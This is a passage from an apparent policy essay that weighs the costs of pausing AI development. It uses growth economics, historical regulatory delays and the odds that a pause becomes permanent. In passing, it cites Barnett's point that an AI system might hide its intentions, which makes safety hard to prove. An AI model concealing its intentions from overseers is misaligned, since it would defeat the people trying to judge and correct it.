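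Bostrom replied that governments act much more as if they were serving existing citizens than everyone who might ever live. Another commenter mentioned a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the plainest version of the question. But people can care about future generations without caring about them as much as people alive today, and even a little concern may change the answer.

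The commenter who found the slip in Bostrom's table tested this by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make the future safer. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for purely selfish people is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they give up 10 percent of that, leaving 1,008 years, they can wait 11 years, which lowers the risk to about 6 percent. People who expect to live for a thousand years might well accept that.

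An earlier model also gives different answers for humanity and for selfish individuals. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can.)

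In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström adds that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, but doesn't require unanimity because that would amount to a ban. He says that Bostrom's silence about consent suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He also complains that by considering only people alive today, Bostrom leaves himself a way to disown the reckless advice that follows, if challenged.

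Bostrom argued in his reply to Kulveit that a doctor can work out the odds of an operation even though the patient decides whether to have it. This defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand for consent, since no one has yet agreed to anything. That demand also applies to a long pause. A government that delays a cure for ageing by ten years imposes a serious loss on people who are 85, and they might not agree to it either. Still, a launch differs from a pause in an important way, because it adds a new risk to those people already live with.

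### If AI doesn't end ageing soon

Bostrom's results also depend on AI making people live vastly longer. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months, but it grows to 10.8 years if AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, even at the model's inflated death rate. Some commenters doubted that everyone would get the treatments. If AI gave 1,400 years of life to only a few thousand billionaires, the average person would gain almost nothing. Others pointed out that death may not be the worst outcome, because a few people who controlled superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

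Ageing research might also succeed without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people learning that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then mean as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would today. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one commenter considered a glaring omission in a paper about how long to wait. Bostrom replied that progress has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, it would be better to pause late, after those weaker systems exist. Existing models may also help find treatments that reduce deaths during the wait, which is a reason to let people keep using them during a slowdown.

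### Barnett's defence

Barnett, who also prioritizes living people, welcomed Bostrom's paper. He argued in the comments that delaying medical progress would gravely harm billions of people alive today, and that LessWrong readers avoid this fact even though their own parents are among those billions. One reader replied that many people there already dread losing their families to AI.

Barnett is right that these deaths are a real loss, and leaving them out treats the people who die as interchangeable with those who come later. But counting them doesn't by itself show that AI should go faster. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who are alive today, and their deaths count under a person-affecting view too. At 62 million deaths a year, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies about fifteen months of delay, compared with ten months using Barnett's higher figure for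 annual deaths.

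## Judging whether the lost ground is made up

Someone who dies during a delay never gets the benefits, but people who live through it may end up with treatments and incomes as good as they would otherwise have had. Whether they do depends largely on how the delay affects research.

Economists have theories about what happens to knowledge when research stops, and they have estimated what particular delays cost. The theories are useful here because most of the estimates are based on an assumption that the lost ground is or isn't made up.

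### A year without research

In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, the growth rate of knowledge depends only on how much research people do. Suppose researchers normally add 1 percent to the world's knowledge each year, and they all stop work for a year. When they return, knowledge grows by 1 percent a year again, so it stays about 1 percent below the level it would have reached without the break forever. Each later advance therefore arrives a year late.

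Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously without making growth any faster. In his model, ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives a simple version:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β).

A is the stock of knowledge, R is the amount of research, and β, which Jones also writes as 1 − φ, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, this is Romer's model. If β is 3, a 1 percent increase in knowledge makes the same amount of research about 3 percent less productive.

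After a break, the effect works in the researchers' favor, because they return to a field where more of the easier ideas are still waiting. Let g be the baseline growth rate and x the gap, as a share of the baseline. Knowledge then grows at g(1 − x)^(−β), which is close to g(1 + βx) when the gap is small. The extra growth, βgx, is what closes the gap, so the gap shrinks each year by a share

c = βg = (1 − φ)g.

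If β is 3 and g is 1 percent, c is 3 percent. Knowledge that is 1 percent behind grows by 1.03 percent a year instead of 1 percent. The half-life of the gap is 0.693/0.03, or about 23 years, so a one-year break in 2027 would still leave knowledge half a percent behind in 2051.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated β by comparing the growth of research with its results. Since the 1930s, research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold, while productivity growth has fallen by nearly half. This gives a β of 3.4 for the whole economy. Jones puts the estimate in the 2020 journal version at about 3. The same method gives very different values of β for particular fields, but the half-lives are much closer together:

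| Field | β | Growth per year | Gap closes per year | Half-life of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, Jones's round figures | 3 | 1 percent | 3 percent | 23 years |
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | 3.4 | 1.5 percent | 5.3 percent | 13 years |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 35 percent | 7 percent | 10 years |
| Corn yields, one of two measures | 7.2 | 1.4 percent | 10 percent | 7 years |

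The last two columns are based on the rate at which Bloom and colleagues find research productivity falling. In this model, the two rates are equal. The model may not be reliable in every field. On one of the two measures, cotton research became more productive over time, and a gap in such a field would widen.

Jones also gives a table of half-lives, which is easy to misuse. When β is 3 and growth starts at 2 percent, the half-life is 14 years, but that is how long the growth *rate* takes to get halfway back to its normal 1 percent, for example after a country permanently expands research. After a short break, the growth rate starts very close to normal, and his formula gives 23 years.

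Even if the gap takes 23 years to halve, catching up cuts the loss from being behind by three quarters, assuming 2 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate.

### Research inputs during a pause

In Jones's model, A^β rises by βR every year, so it acts as a running total of all past research. A year's break removes one year's research from that total. The missing amount stays the same while the total grows, so it becomes a shrinking share of the total. If research grows by 3 percent a year, the gap closes by 3 percent a year, whatever the value of β.

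This assumes that research resumes at the size it would have reached without the break, because universities kept training scientists or factories kept making chips in the meantime. If these inputs also stop growing for a year, every later year's research comes a year late too, so the break only postpones it.

The table shows how far behind knowledge would be after a one-year halt in research, in months:

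| Years since research resumed | Inputs stop growing during the halt | Inputs keep growing 3 percent a year | Inputs keep doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 12 | 8.9 | Less than a day |

The doubling is an invented figure, but AI companies have been adding computing power much faster than 3 percent a year. If computing power is the main input to AI research and keeps growing through a year-long pause, most of the lost year could be made up within two years. Under the same theory, if the pause also stops the growth of computing power, none of the lost year is made up.

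If research shrinks permanently, income stays permanently below the level it would otherwise have reached. In Jones's rough estimate for the American economy, long-run income rises with the cube root of research effort. If a pause drove away a tenth of all researchers for good, income would eventually be about 3.5 percent lower than otherwise. By the earlier comparison, a permanent loss of that size is slightly worse than a year's delay at a 3 percent discount rate. But this loss would take decades to build up, which lowers its present value.

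Judging whether a slowdown will lead to catch-up, postponement or permanent loss therefore largely means forecasting what will happen to researchers and computing power. That is hard, but easier than asking in the abstract whether progress "bounces back".

### Delays priced with an assumed pattern

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated what India lost because its government did not approve the rice between 2002 and 2012.

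They valued a year of healthy life at only 500 dollars, used a discount rate of 3 percent, and took the pessimistic case from an earlier study of the rice's effects. On these assumptions, the program would have been worth 2.76 billion dollars if it had begun in 2002, but 2.06 billion if it began in 2012. The delay therefore cost 707 million dollars and led to the loss of 1.4 million years of healthy life, or 2.0 million without discounting.

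The loss is 25.6 percent of the program's value, exactly what the formula for pure postponement gives for ten years at a 3 percent discount rate. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that the benefits would last forever and that the whole stream would simply start ten years later. They did not test whether India could have caught up after a late start. It might have partly caught up, because plant breeders greatly increased the beta-carotene in the rice while India waited, and farmers might have adopted the improved rice faster.

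The paper also calculates that waiting made sense only if the Indian government saw approving the rice as costing at least 199 million dollars a year, including political trouble. That figure is easily mistaken for the yearly loss. In a later reply to critics, Wesseler and Zilberman wrote that misguided regulation had cost "millions of healthy life years and billions of dollars". The loss does reach billions in their optimistic case, at about 4.8 billion dollars by the same formula, but not in the pessimistic one.

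The usual source on mobile phones is Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997). Hausman argued that the technology was ready in the early 1970s, but that indecision at the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), delayed mobile service by seven to ten years. Service began in Chicago in late 1983, later than in Scandinavia and Japan.

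Hausman estimates how much more people would have paid for a service than they actually did. From how demand changes with price, he works out the price at which nobody would buy. In his simplest calculation for voice messaging, another delayed service, that price is about 13 dollars a month, while the actual price was about 8. Subscribers then gain 2.50 dollars a month on average, because some would have paid nearly 13 dollars and others little more than 8. The total for 16 million subscribers is 480 million dollars a year. With a more realistic demand curve, in which a few people would pay much more, the gain is 1.27 billion dollars a year.

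He estimates that mobile phones were worth between 31 and 50 billion dollars a year to American consumers by 1994. To find the loss from the delay, he imagines that by 1983 Americans had already had mobile phones for ten years:

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher and demand half as great | $16.7 billion |

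Multiplying any of these yearly figures by the length of the delay would be a mistake. Hausman puts the total loss closer to 100 billion dollars than to the 335 billion that ten years at 33.5 billion would give. His 33.5 billion is for one of the most expensive years, since few people would have owned a mobile phone in the first years after an earlier launch.

Hausman did not measure recovery either, because he projected demand from the 1990s back onto the 1980s without asking whether Americans took up mobile phones faster because they had waited. His paper contains a hint of catch-up among companies. In most cities, one of the two licensed phone companies started a year or two before the other, yet by 1996 the late starter had significantly more customers in many of those cities. But the late starters could resell their rival's service while they waited, and could learn from it afterwards.

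The best-known work on drug approval examines a speed-up rather than a slowdown. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, American drug companies pay fees and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews their drugs faster. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 to 14.2 months between 1991 and 2002. They attribute about two thirds of the fall, or nearly seven months, to the acts.

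Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimate in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that this earlier access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the years lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons is about 56,000. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun value the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the harm from reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The lowest figure for the gain is only slightly above the highest figure for the harm.

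Philipson and colleagues calculated the life-years by converting an economic gain into health, not by counting patients. Judging from the dollar figures, they seem to have valued each year of life at $100,000. The result measures the value of having the same drugs several months earlier, so it doesn't show whether patients who got them late eventually caught up.

### Losses followed for years afterwards

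Studies of whole economies come closer to measuring recovery. Lant Pritchett and colleagues, in *Trillions Gained and Lost* (2016), identify when a country's growth rate changed and compare its later income with what it would have earned without the change. They use three baselines. In the first, the country keeps growing at its old rate. In the second, it grows at the world average. The third lies between the two, because unusually fast or slow growth tends not to last. They estimate that Iran's collapse between 1976 and 1988 cost $143,000 per person in present value.

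This method measures how far a country has fallen behind by the end of a bad period, but it treats the following years as a separate episode. It is therefore better for measuring the loss from a slowdown than for showing whether the country later recovers it. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, since a country that was booming before a slowdown looks much worse off if the baseline is a continued boom.

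In *Growth Dynamics* (2008), Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena used data on 190 countries to estimate how output usually develops in the ten years after a financial or political crisis. Output fell by 4 to 16 percent, depending on the type of crisis. After most types, countries regained less than one percentage point of the loss within ten years. Output partially rebounded only after civil wars.

Even the slow catch-up in Jones's model would do better than this. If a country lost 10 percent of its output and closed 3 percent of the remaining gap each year, it would regain about 2.6 points in ten years. One explanation is that crises do lasting harm, for example by causing banks to stop lending and companies to cancel investments. Another is that output before the crisis was higher than the country could sustain, so some of it would have been lost anyway. These results are the best evidence here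 for a permanent loss in the level of output, but a financial crisis is much more chaotic than a pause that companies can plan for.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

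The study did measure a recovery, but the programmers recovered while the ban was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sharp increase in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions, so many Italians had probably regained access to ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a later version with more than 36,000 programmers, found mixed effects instead of a simple fall. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because the estimate changes so much with the sample, it is weak support for any claim about the harm from losing AI, let alone from a year's delay.

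Companies have also released some AI products later in Europe than in the United States. Apple's AI features, for instance, reached iPhones in the European Union in spring 2025, about five months after they reached American ones. Comparing how much Europeans and Americans use such features several years later could show whether late users catch up. This comparison would be better evidence than the Italian ban, because the delay was longer and the product was harder to get by other means.

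But none of these cases stopped progress at the frontier. OpenAI kept improving its models while Italians were locked out, and Americans who bought their first mobile phone in 1984 got 1984 equipment rather than 1974 equipment. Jones warns against applying his model to single countries because Luxembourg and Singapore, for example, grow mostly through ideas from elsewhere. A country that falls behind can copy the leaders, but if a slowdown binds every developer, there is nobody ahead to copy.

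National delays are therefore likely to make recovery look easier than it would be. They can still help show how quickly people take up a technology once it becomes available. Looking at what developers could keep doing during a pause is more useful for judging whether the technology itself would catch up.

### What could speed up recovery in AI

Computing power is the most important example. If a pause limits only the training of stronger models, companies can keep installing chips and using them to serve customers. When the pause ends, they can move many of those chips to research and resume with far more computing power than they had before. Larsen and Dean's plan to shift computing power toward serving customers would leave the chips in place and give companies a reason to keep buying more.

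Researchers could also improve their methods during a slowdown, unless the rules forbid it. They could test new designs and ways of training on small models, and use existing large ones to write code and analyze experiments. Lifland expects Anthropic's six-week delay to lose so little time because of this kind of continued work. A ban on all capability research would remove most of this advantage, even if it lasted no longer than six weeks.

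Customers can also prepare. A hospital that spends the pause digitizing its records and training its staff on current models could make good use of a stronger model sooner after its release. The benefits would start late but rise faster, making up lost ground even if the models themselves stay a year behind.

Doubling the number of chips doesn't always halve the time an experiment takes, and many experiments can't begin until researchers have seen the results of earlier ones. The table above, with inputs that double every year, leaves out these bottlenecks, so it probably shows recovery at its fastest. Catch-up also can't begin until the slowdown ends, and under a standing rule like Amodei's waiting period, the slowdown would continue.

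A fast recovery is good for people waiting for cures, but it also gives safety researchers less time. If developers make up ten months of a one-year pause within two years, models after that date arrive only about two months later than they would have without the pause. It would therefore be inconsistent to assume rapid catch-up when estimating the pause's harm, but a full year of extra preparation for those later models when estimating its safety benefits.

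### What could prevent it

Chip factories take years to build and need customers for years afterwards. If a one-year pause leads their owners to delay construction by a year, computing power arrives late and AI development does not catch up after the pause. If the owners cancel the factories and nobody replaces them, some of the loss is lasting. Restrictions on chips are therefore likely to have longer effects than restrictions on training, even when both last a year.

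A pause could also break up research teams. Published papers and saved models would survive, but much of what a team knows about why experiments fail is in its members' heads. People who leave for other work may not come back, and their replacements would have to relearn some of what they knew. This probably matters little if a pause lasts a few months, because companies could keep paying their staff. It matters more if a pause lasts several years or nobody knows when it will end.

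The expectation of further pauses could do harm even after the first one ends. Hausman describes a similar problem in the FCC's 1996 pricing rules, which required local phone companies to sell successful new services to competitors at cost. A company that recovers only the cost of its successful services cannot cover the cost of those that fail. For example, if two projects cost $1 million each and only one succeeds, the company needs to earn at least $2 million from it to break even. If a rule limits those earnings to $1 million, the company loses $1 million overall.

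Hausman had testified for the phone companies, so he was not a neutral judge of those rules, but the arithmetic is sound and could apply to AI. If investors expect governments to stop each model just as it becomes valuable enough to repay earlier failures, they will put less money into research even in years without a pause. They have much less reason to cut back permanently if they expect a single pause under known rules.

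This makes the terms of a pause nearly as important as its length. A government that wants to delay AI's benefits without permanently reducing them could set an end date or clear conditions for ending the pause, without restricting the construction of chip factories and power plants. If companies canceled factories anyway, that would be a sign of a loss that outlasts the pause, years before it appeared in income or health figures.

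## Judging whether a pause might never end

The losses calculated so far are for pauses that end. If a pause planned for one year never ends, people lose the whole benefit stream, V, instead of about 3 percent of it. Even a small chance of this can add more to the expected loss than the planned year does.

### The break-even chance

Let n be the chance that a pause planned to last T years never ends. The planned delay costs (1 − e^(−rT))V either way. If the pause then becomes permanent, people also lose the delayed stream, which was still worth e^(−rT)V. The risk of permanence therefore adds n × e^(−rT)V to the expected cost. That equals the cost of the planned delay when

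n = (1 − e^(−rT))/e^(−rT) = e^(rT) − 1.

For a short pause, the break-even chance is close to rT. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a 3 percent chance that a one-year pause never ends therefore loses about as much expected value as the year's delay. If the benefits are worth 1 trillion dollars a year, the delay costs 0.99 trillion, and a 3 percent chance of losing the remaining 32.3 trillion in present value costs about the same. V cancels out of the formula, so the result is the same for flat and growing streams of benefits. If the world would partly catch up after a pause that ends, the delay costs less and the break-even chance is lower.

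| Planned length | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 percent | 0.8 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 1 year | 2.0 percent | 3.0 percent | 7.3 percent |
| 2 years | 4.1 percent | 6.2 percent | 15 percent |
| 5 years | 11 percent | 16 percent | 42 percent |
| 10 years | 22 percent | 35 percent | None |

The last entry is "none" because a ten-year pause at a 7 percent discount rate already loses just over half of V, so even a pause certain to be permanent couldn't double the loss. For someone who doesn't discount and expects a steady stream of benefits for a million years, a one-in-a-million chance that the pause is permanent should matter as much as a one-year delay.

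The value of n should be how much the pause *raises* the chance of a permanent ban. Governments might ban advanced AI after a disaster even if nobody had paused. A pause that prevented the disaster would make that ban less likely, so n could be negative.

### Thirty years late

A pause that lasts for decades is easier to imagine than one that lasts forever. A 30-year delay loses 45 percent of V at a discount rate of 2 percent, 59 percent at 3 percent and 88 percent at 7 percent. The table also shows how likely each outcome would have to be to double the expected loss from a one-year pause.

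| Discount rate | Loss from a 30-year delay | Break-even chance that the pause never ends | Break-even chance that it lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 14 percent of V | 0.5 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 2 percent | 45 percent of V | 2.0 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 3 percent | 59 percent of V | 3.0 percent | 5.2 percent |
| 7 percent | 88 percent of V | 7.3 percent | 8.3 percent |

At a discount rate of 7 percent, it matters little whether a stalled pause would last thirty years or forever, because benefits that arrive in thirty years are worth little today. At half a percent it matters a great deal, since most of the value at stake would survive a thirty-year delay but be lost if the pause never ended. A person who is 70 today would probably miss the benefits in either case, whatever the discount rate.

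### Momentum and postponement

The LessWrong essay by wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, and to growing investment. Moore's law depends on the general progress of civilization, while investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. According to the essay, progress looks exponential only because spending keeps rising, and investors will be hard to win back once a pause breaks the momentum. It concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which investment in the field shrinks.

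Moore's law would still hold, as the essay accepts, so the benefits may come decades late rather than never. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, quoted in *what happens if we have another ai winter*, said that the biggest training run of 2020 cost 3 to 5 million dollars and that the cost had risen about 300-fold in the five years since. In the 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that pace, a fixed budget would take 17 to 25 years to buy 300 times as much computing power. If frightened investors also cut the budget by 90%, making up for the cut would take another 7 to 10 years. Better algorithms would shorten both waits.

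Kokotajlo also doubted that spending could keep growing so fast. Five more years at the same pace would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030, which he thought technology companies couldn't afford. He therefore expected "a bit of an AI winter" unless AI had transformed the economy by then. If he is right, AI development may lose momentum even without a pause, and a critic who blames a pause for all the lost momentum is overstating its effect.

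Bostrom's worries are more political. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which mostly favors short pauses, lists ways a badly executed pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Companies may spend their time on paperwork that doesn't improve safety. Enforcement may require a powerful control apparatus that outlives its purpose. He also warns that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever making it permanent.

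He suggests two ways this could happen. Governments could think "not today" every time the launch date comes round, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Delay could also be endless even if everyone is consistent. The people who decide will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so it may suit them to wait a few decades. By the time they are old, others in good health will have taken their place.

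Bostrom expects competition to keep most pauses from becoming permanent. If one leading company pauses alone, its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if a popular movement against AI led to it. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development can't continue anywhere. Anyone who assumes that a slowdown binds every developer is therefore also assuming that no rival is left to force a restart.

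Barnett adds that a pause might continue by default because nobody can strictly prove that a new AI system is safe if it might be hiding its intentions. He doubts that companies could meet such a standard within decades. He also expects AI to jump ahead when a long pause ends, and thinks governments may extend the pause because they expect that jump. Fast catch-up, which reduces the losses from an ordinary delay, could therefore make the delay harder to end.

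In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. That is well above the break-even figures for a one-year pause, but it isn't an estimate of n, because it includes bans that were never meant to be temporary and restrictions that end after a few decades. It also doesn't show how much a short pause would add to the chance.

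### A falling stock market

In May 2026, an investor worried about his own portfolio modeled the financial effects of a pause. In his main scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, slowing the advance of AI capabilities to a fifth of its usual speed. The S&P 500 index of American shares immediately falls by 27.8 percent. It falls by 27.5 percent if the pause lasts one year and by 29.6 percent if it lasts four.

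If a pause only postpones AI's benefits, a four-year pause reduces V by 11.3 percent at a 3 percent discount rate, compared with 3 percent for a one-year pause. Length matters less in the investor's model, partly because he assumes that regulation will hold AI to half its unrestricted rate of progress after the pause. In his model, a two-year pause reduces AI revenue in 2040 from 201 trillion dollars to 26 trillion, a level it would have passed between 2034 and 2035 without the pause. AI is therefore more than five years behind in 2040, and the gap is still widening. Having strict rather than weak rules after the pause deepens the fall in shares from 24.5 to 30.3 percent, a bigger change than lengthening the pause from one year to four.

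Some of the fall is also panic, since companies outside AI lose 12 percent of their value at once but recover nearly all of it within a year. Share prices also reflect what owners expect to earn, which can be far less than customers gain. A patient cured by a cheap drug may value the cure at a hundred times what the maker earns from it, and the index doesn't capture that difference.

The model is more informative about whether investment would survive. If a one-year pause hits the market nearly as hard as a four-year one, keeping it short does little to reassure investors, which supports wolajacy's argument. In the model, the companies that train frontier models are still worth 64 percent less a year after the pause begins than they were before it. But total AI revenue falls by only 2 percent in 2028 and grows by a third in 2029, which does not look like an AI winter. Shareholders' losses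 would also give them a strong reason to lobby for an early end to the pause.

### Reasons to expect a restart

Grace compares people who fear a permanent pause to a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She also sees no reason to trust present society with the decision so much more than future society. She is right that people won't forget about AI, but they could remember it and still keep putting it off, like Bostrom's swimmer at the water. Her point about future society is better, because if people in 2050 know much more about AI and still choose to wait, they may have good reasons, and a forecast made in 2026 may have overstated what they are giving up.

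Rivalry could also end a pause. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational actor who wants to survive could choose to pause, however dangerous superintelligence might be. If that were true, no pause would begin and there would be no loss to estimate. Barnett's comparison with tax havens is more useful, because it allows for an agreement that later breaks down. Governments would gain by eliminating tax havens together, but they haven't done so because any single country can profit by refusing to cooperate. A country that built advanced AI while others paused might profit far more.

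Technical progress would make it cheaper to break a pause. According to Barnett, even if a ban raised the cost of producing computer hardware by 1,000 percent, a decade of ordinary progress could bring it back down. Carlsmith (2026) notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than large collections of chips. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape the restrictions can do more, which limits how long the restrictions can hold.

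Barnett concludes that keeping AI paused for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. He means this as an objection to long pauses, but it is also a reason to think that a pause is more likely to end very late than to last forever.

### Recombinant DNA and nuclear power

In July 1974 a group of scientists published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *Trust in Science* explains that the letter covered only two types of experiment. One could have spread antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other used DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses.

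The moratorium was also meant to last only until an international conference could assess the risks, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. That conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about seven months after the letter. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that research should go ahead under strict guidelines, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

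Scientists and investors had plenty of reasons to resume gene-cloning research after the moratorium. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, credits an experiment by John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer with a crucial role in changing how scientists and the public felt about the technology. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976. But research didn't return to full speed immediately. In early 1979, Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar conference's organizers, worried that officials weren't relaxing the research guidelines quickly enough.

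After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a moratorium on nuclear energy that was supposed to last three months but became part of a wider plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Barnett expects pressure to extend an AI pause too, for example from people who fear for their jobs.

Building nuclear plants stayed legal in the United States, but total capacity has hardly changed since 1990. Barnett attributes this partly to regulators who could keep tightening requirements without any obvious limit. Nobody had declared a pause, so no end date was set. A new reactor entered service in Georgia in July 2023, so new construction is better described as decades late than as permanently stopped.

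Both countries could get electricity from other sources while they went without new reactors. Someone waiting for a cure that only stronger AI can find has no substitute, so the pressure to restart AI development would probably be greater. AI is therefore closer to recombinant DNA in the demand for it, but it looks more like nuclear power in how hard it is to show that it is safe.

Barnett's other examples also include both temporary and lasting pauses. Governments soon lifted the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but they turned the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests into a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning have lasted. He picked these cases to illustrate both outcomes, so counting them doesn't give a value for n.

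### Expiry, renewal and exemptions

An open-ended pause continues until someone acts to end it, whereas one with an expiry date lapses by default. A proposal can also end the pause when a condition is met instead of on a set date. Lifland, for example, wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. That may be the right standard for safety, but nobody can say when developers will meet it, so an analyst should model it as a range of possible delays that includes several decades.

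A condition for ending a pause works better if outsiders can check it and someone is responsible for acting on it. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be harder to arrange between countries, partly because they may have to share secrets to judge each other's systems. If a treaty provides only for red-lighting, countries would have to negotiate the restart later.

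In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause that one company starts and then ends if other companies don't join. That condition limits how long the pause lasts, though he admits that companies rarely act on evidence as ambiguous as the evidence about a rival's intentions.

The power to renew a pause can matter more than its stated length. Suppose a one-year pause comes up for renewal every year, and the discount rate is 3 percent:

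| Chance of renewal at each vote | Average length | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 3 percent of V |
| 50 percent | 2 years | 6 percent of V |
| 90 percent | 10 years | 23 percent of V |

Even a yearly vote is weak protection against an endless pause if renewal becomes routine. Requiring a fresh majority, or capping the number of renewals, would lower the expected loss. Under Amodei's proposal, each model's waiting period ends automatically after 60 to 90 days, but an agency could "increase it substantially". Whether the agency needs anyone's approval to extend the wait, and whether there is an upper limit, would matter more than the difference between 60 and 90 days.

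Exemptions affect both what people lose during a pause and how easily work can resume. Irving would move staff to safety research and products instead of firing them, which would also keep teams together. A national security exemption is more troubling because, Bostrom warns, it could push AI work into the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses. Development would then never stop entirely, but patients could still wait decades for civilian benefits.

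Exempting chip production from a pause protects the investment needed for a restart, but it also builds up the computing power that would drive the sudden jump Barnett fears. Raising the training limit in steps can reduce this problem, so that governments never have to choose between a full restart and another extension.

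## Checking a published figure: a little progress and a trillion dollars

People who argue about pausing AI often quote cost estimates made for other purposes. In April 2026, Matt Clancy estimated that one year of slightly faster growth would be worth 1.2 trillion dollars to Americans, and by June people were citing the figure in the debate over a pause. Clancy shows all his inputs, so it is easy to check the estimate and see what it implies for a slowdown.

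### Where the 1.2 trillion dollars comes from

In Clancy's example, growth of 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent for one year means technological progress runs 5 percent faster than usual. He therefore adds 5 percent to that year's rise in life expectancy.

| | Income | Longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Usual gain in a year | 2 percent | 0.1 years |
| Extra gain | 0.1 percent | 0.005 years, or 1.8 days |
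| Value per person | $90 a year for 25 years | $1,410, counted once |
| Value for 340 million people | $765 billion | $479 billion |

The 25 years are the time the average American, who is about 40, has left before retiring at 65. The 1,410 dollars come from valuing a year of life at 282,000 dollars, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Health and Human Services uses. At the top of that range, 1.5 million dollars, the health gain would be worth 2.6 trillion and the total would be 3.3 trillion. At the 100,000 dollars that Philipson and colleagues seem to have used for faster drug approval, the total would be 0.9 trillion. The value placed on a year of life can therefore change the total more than threefold, even before discounting.

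Clancy admits to several shortcuts. He holds the income gain at 90 dollars a year, although 0.1 percent of a growing income would also grow, and he doesn't discount it. Including growth would raise the total and discounting would lower it, and at a discount rate of 2 percent the two effects cancel exactly.

The health gain is more of a problem because most of the extra 1.8 days come at the end of life, about forty years away for a 40-year-old. With a discount rate of 3 percent and the value of a year of life rising by 2 percent a year, the 479 billion dollars shrink to about 320 billion. That brings the total closer to 1 trillion than 1.2 trillion, a small change for such a rough estimate.

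### The fuller model

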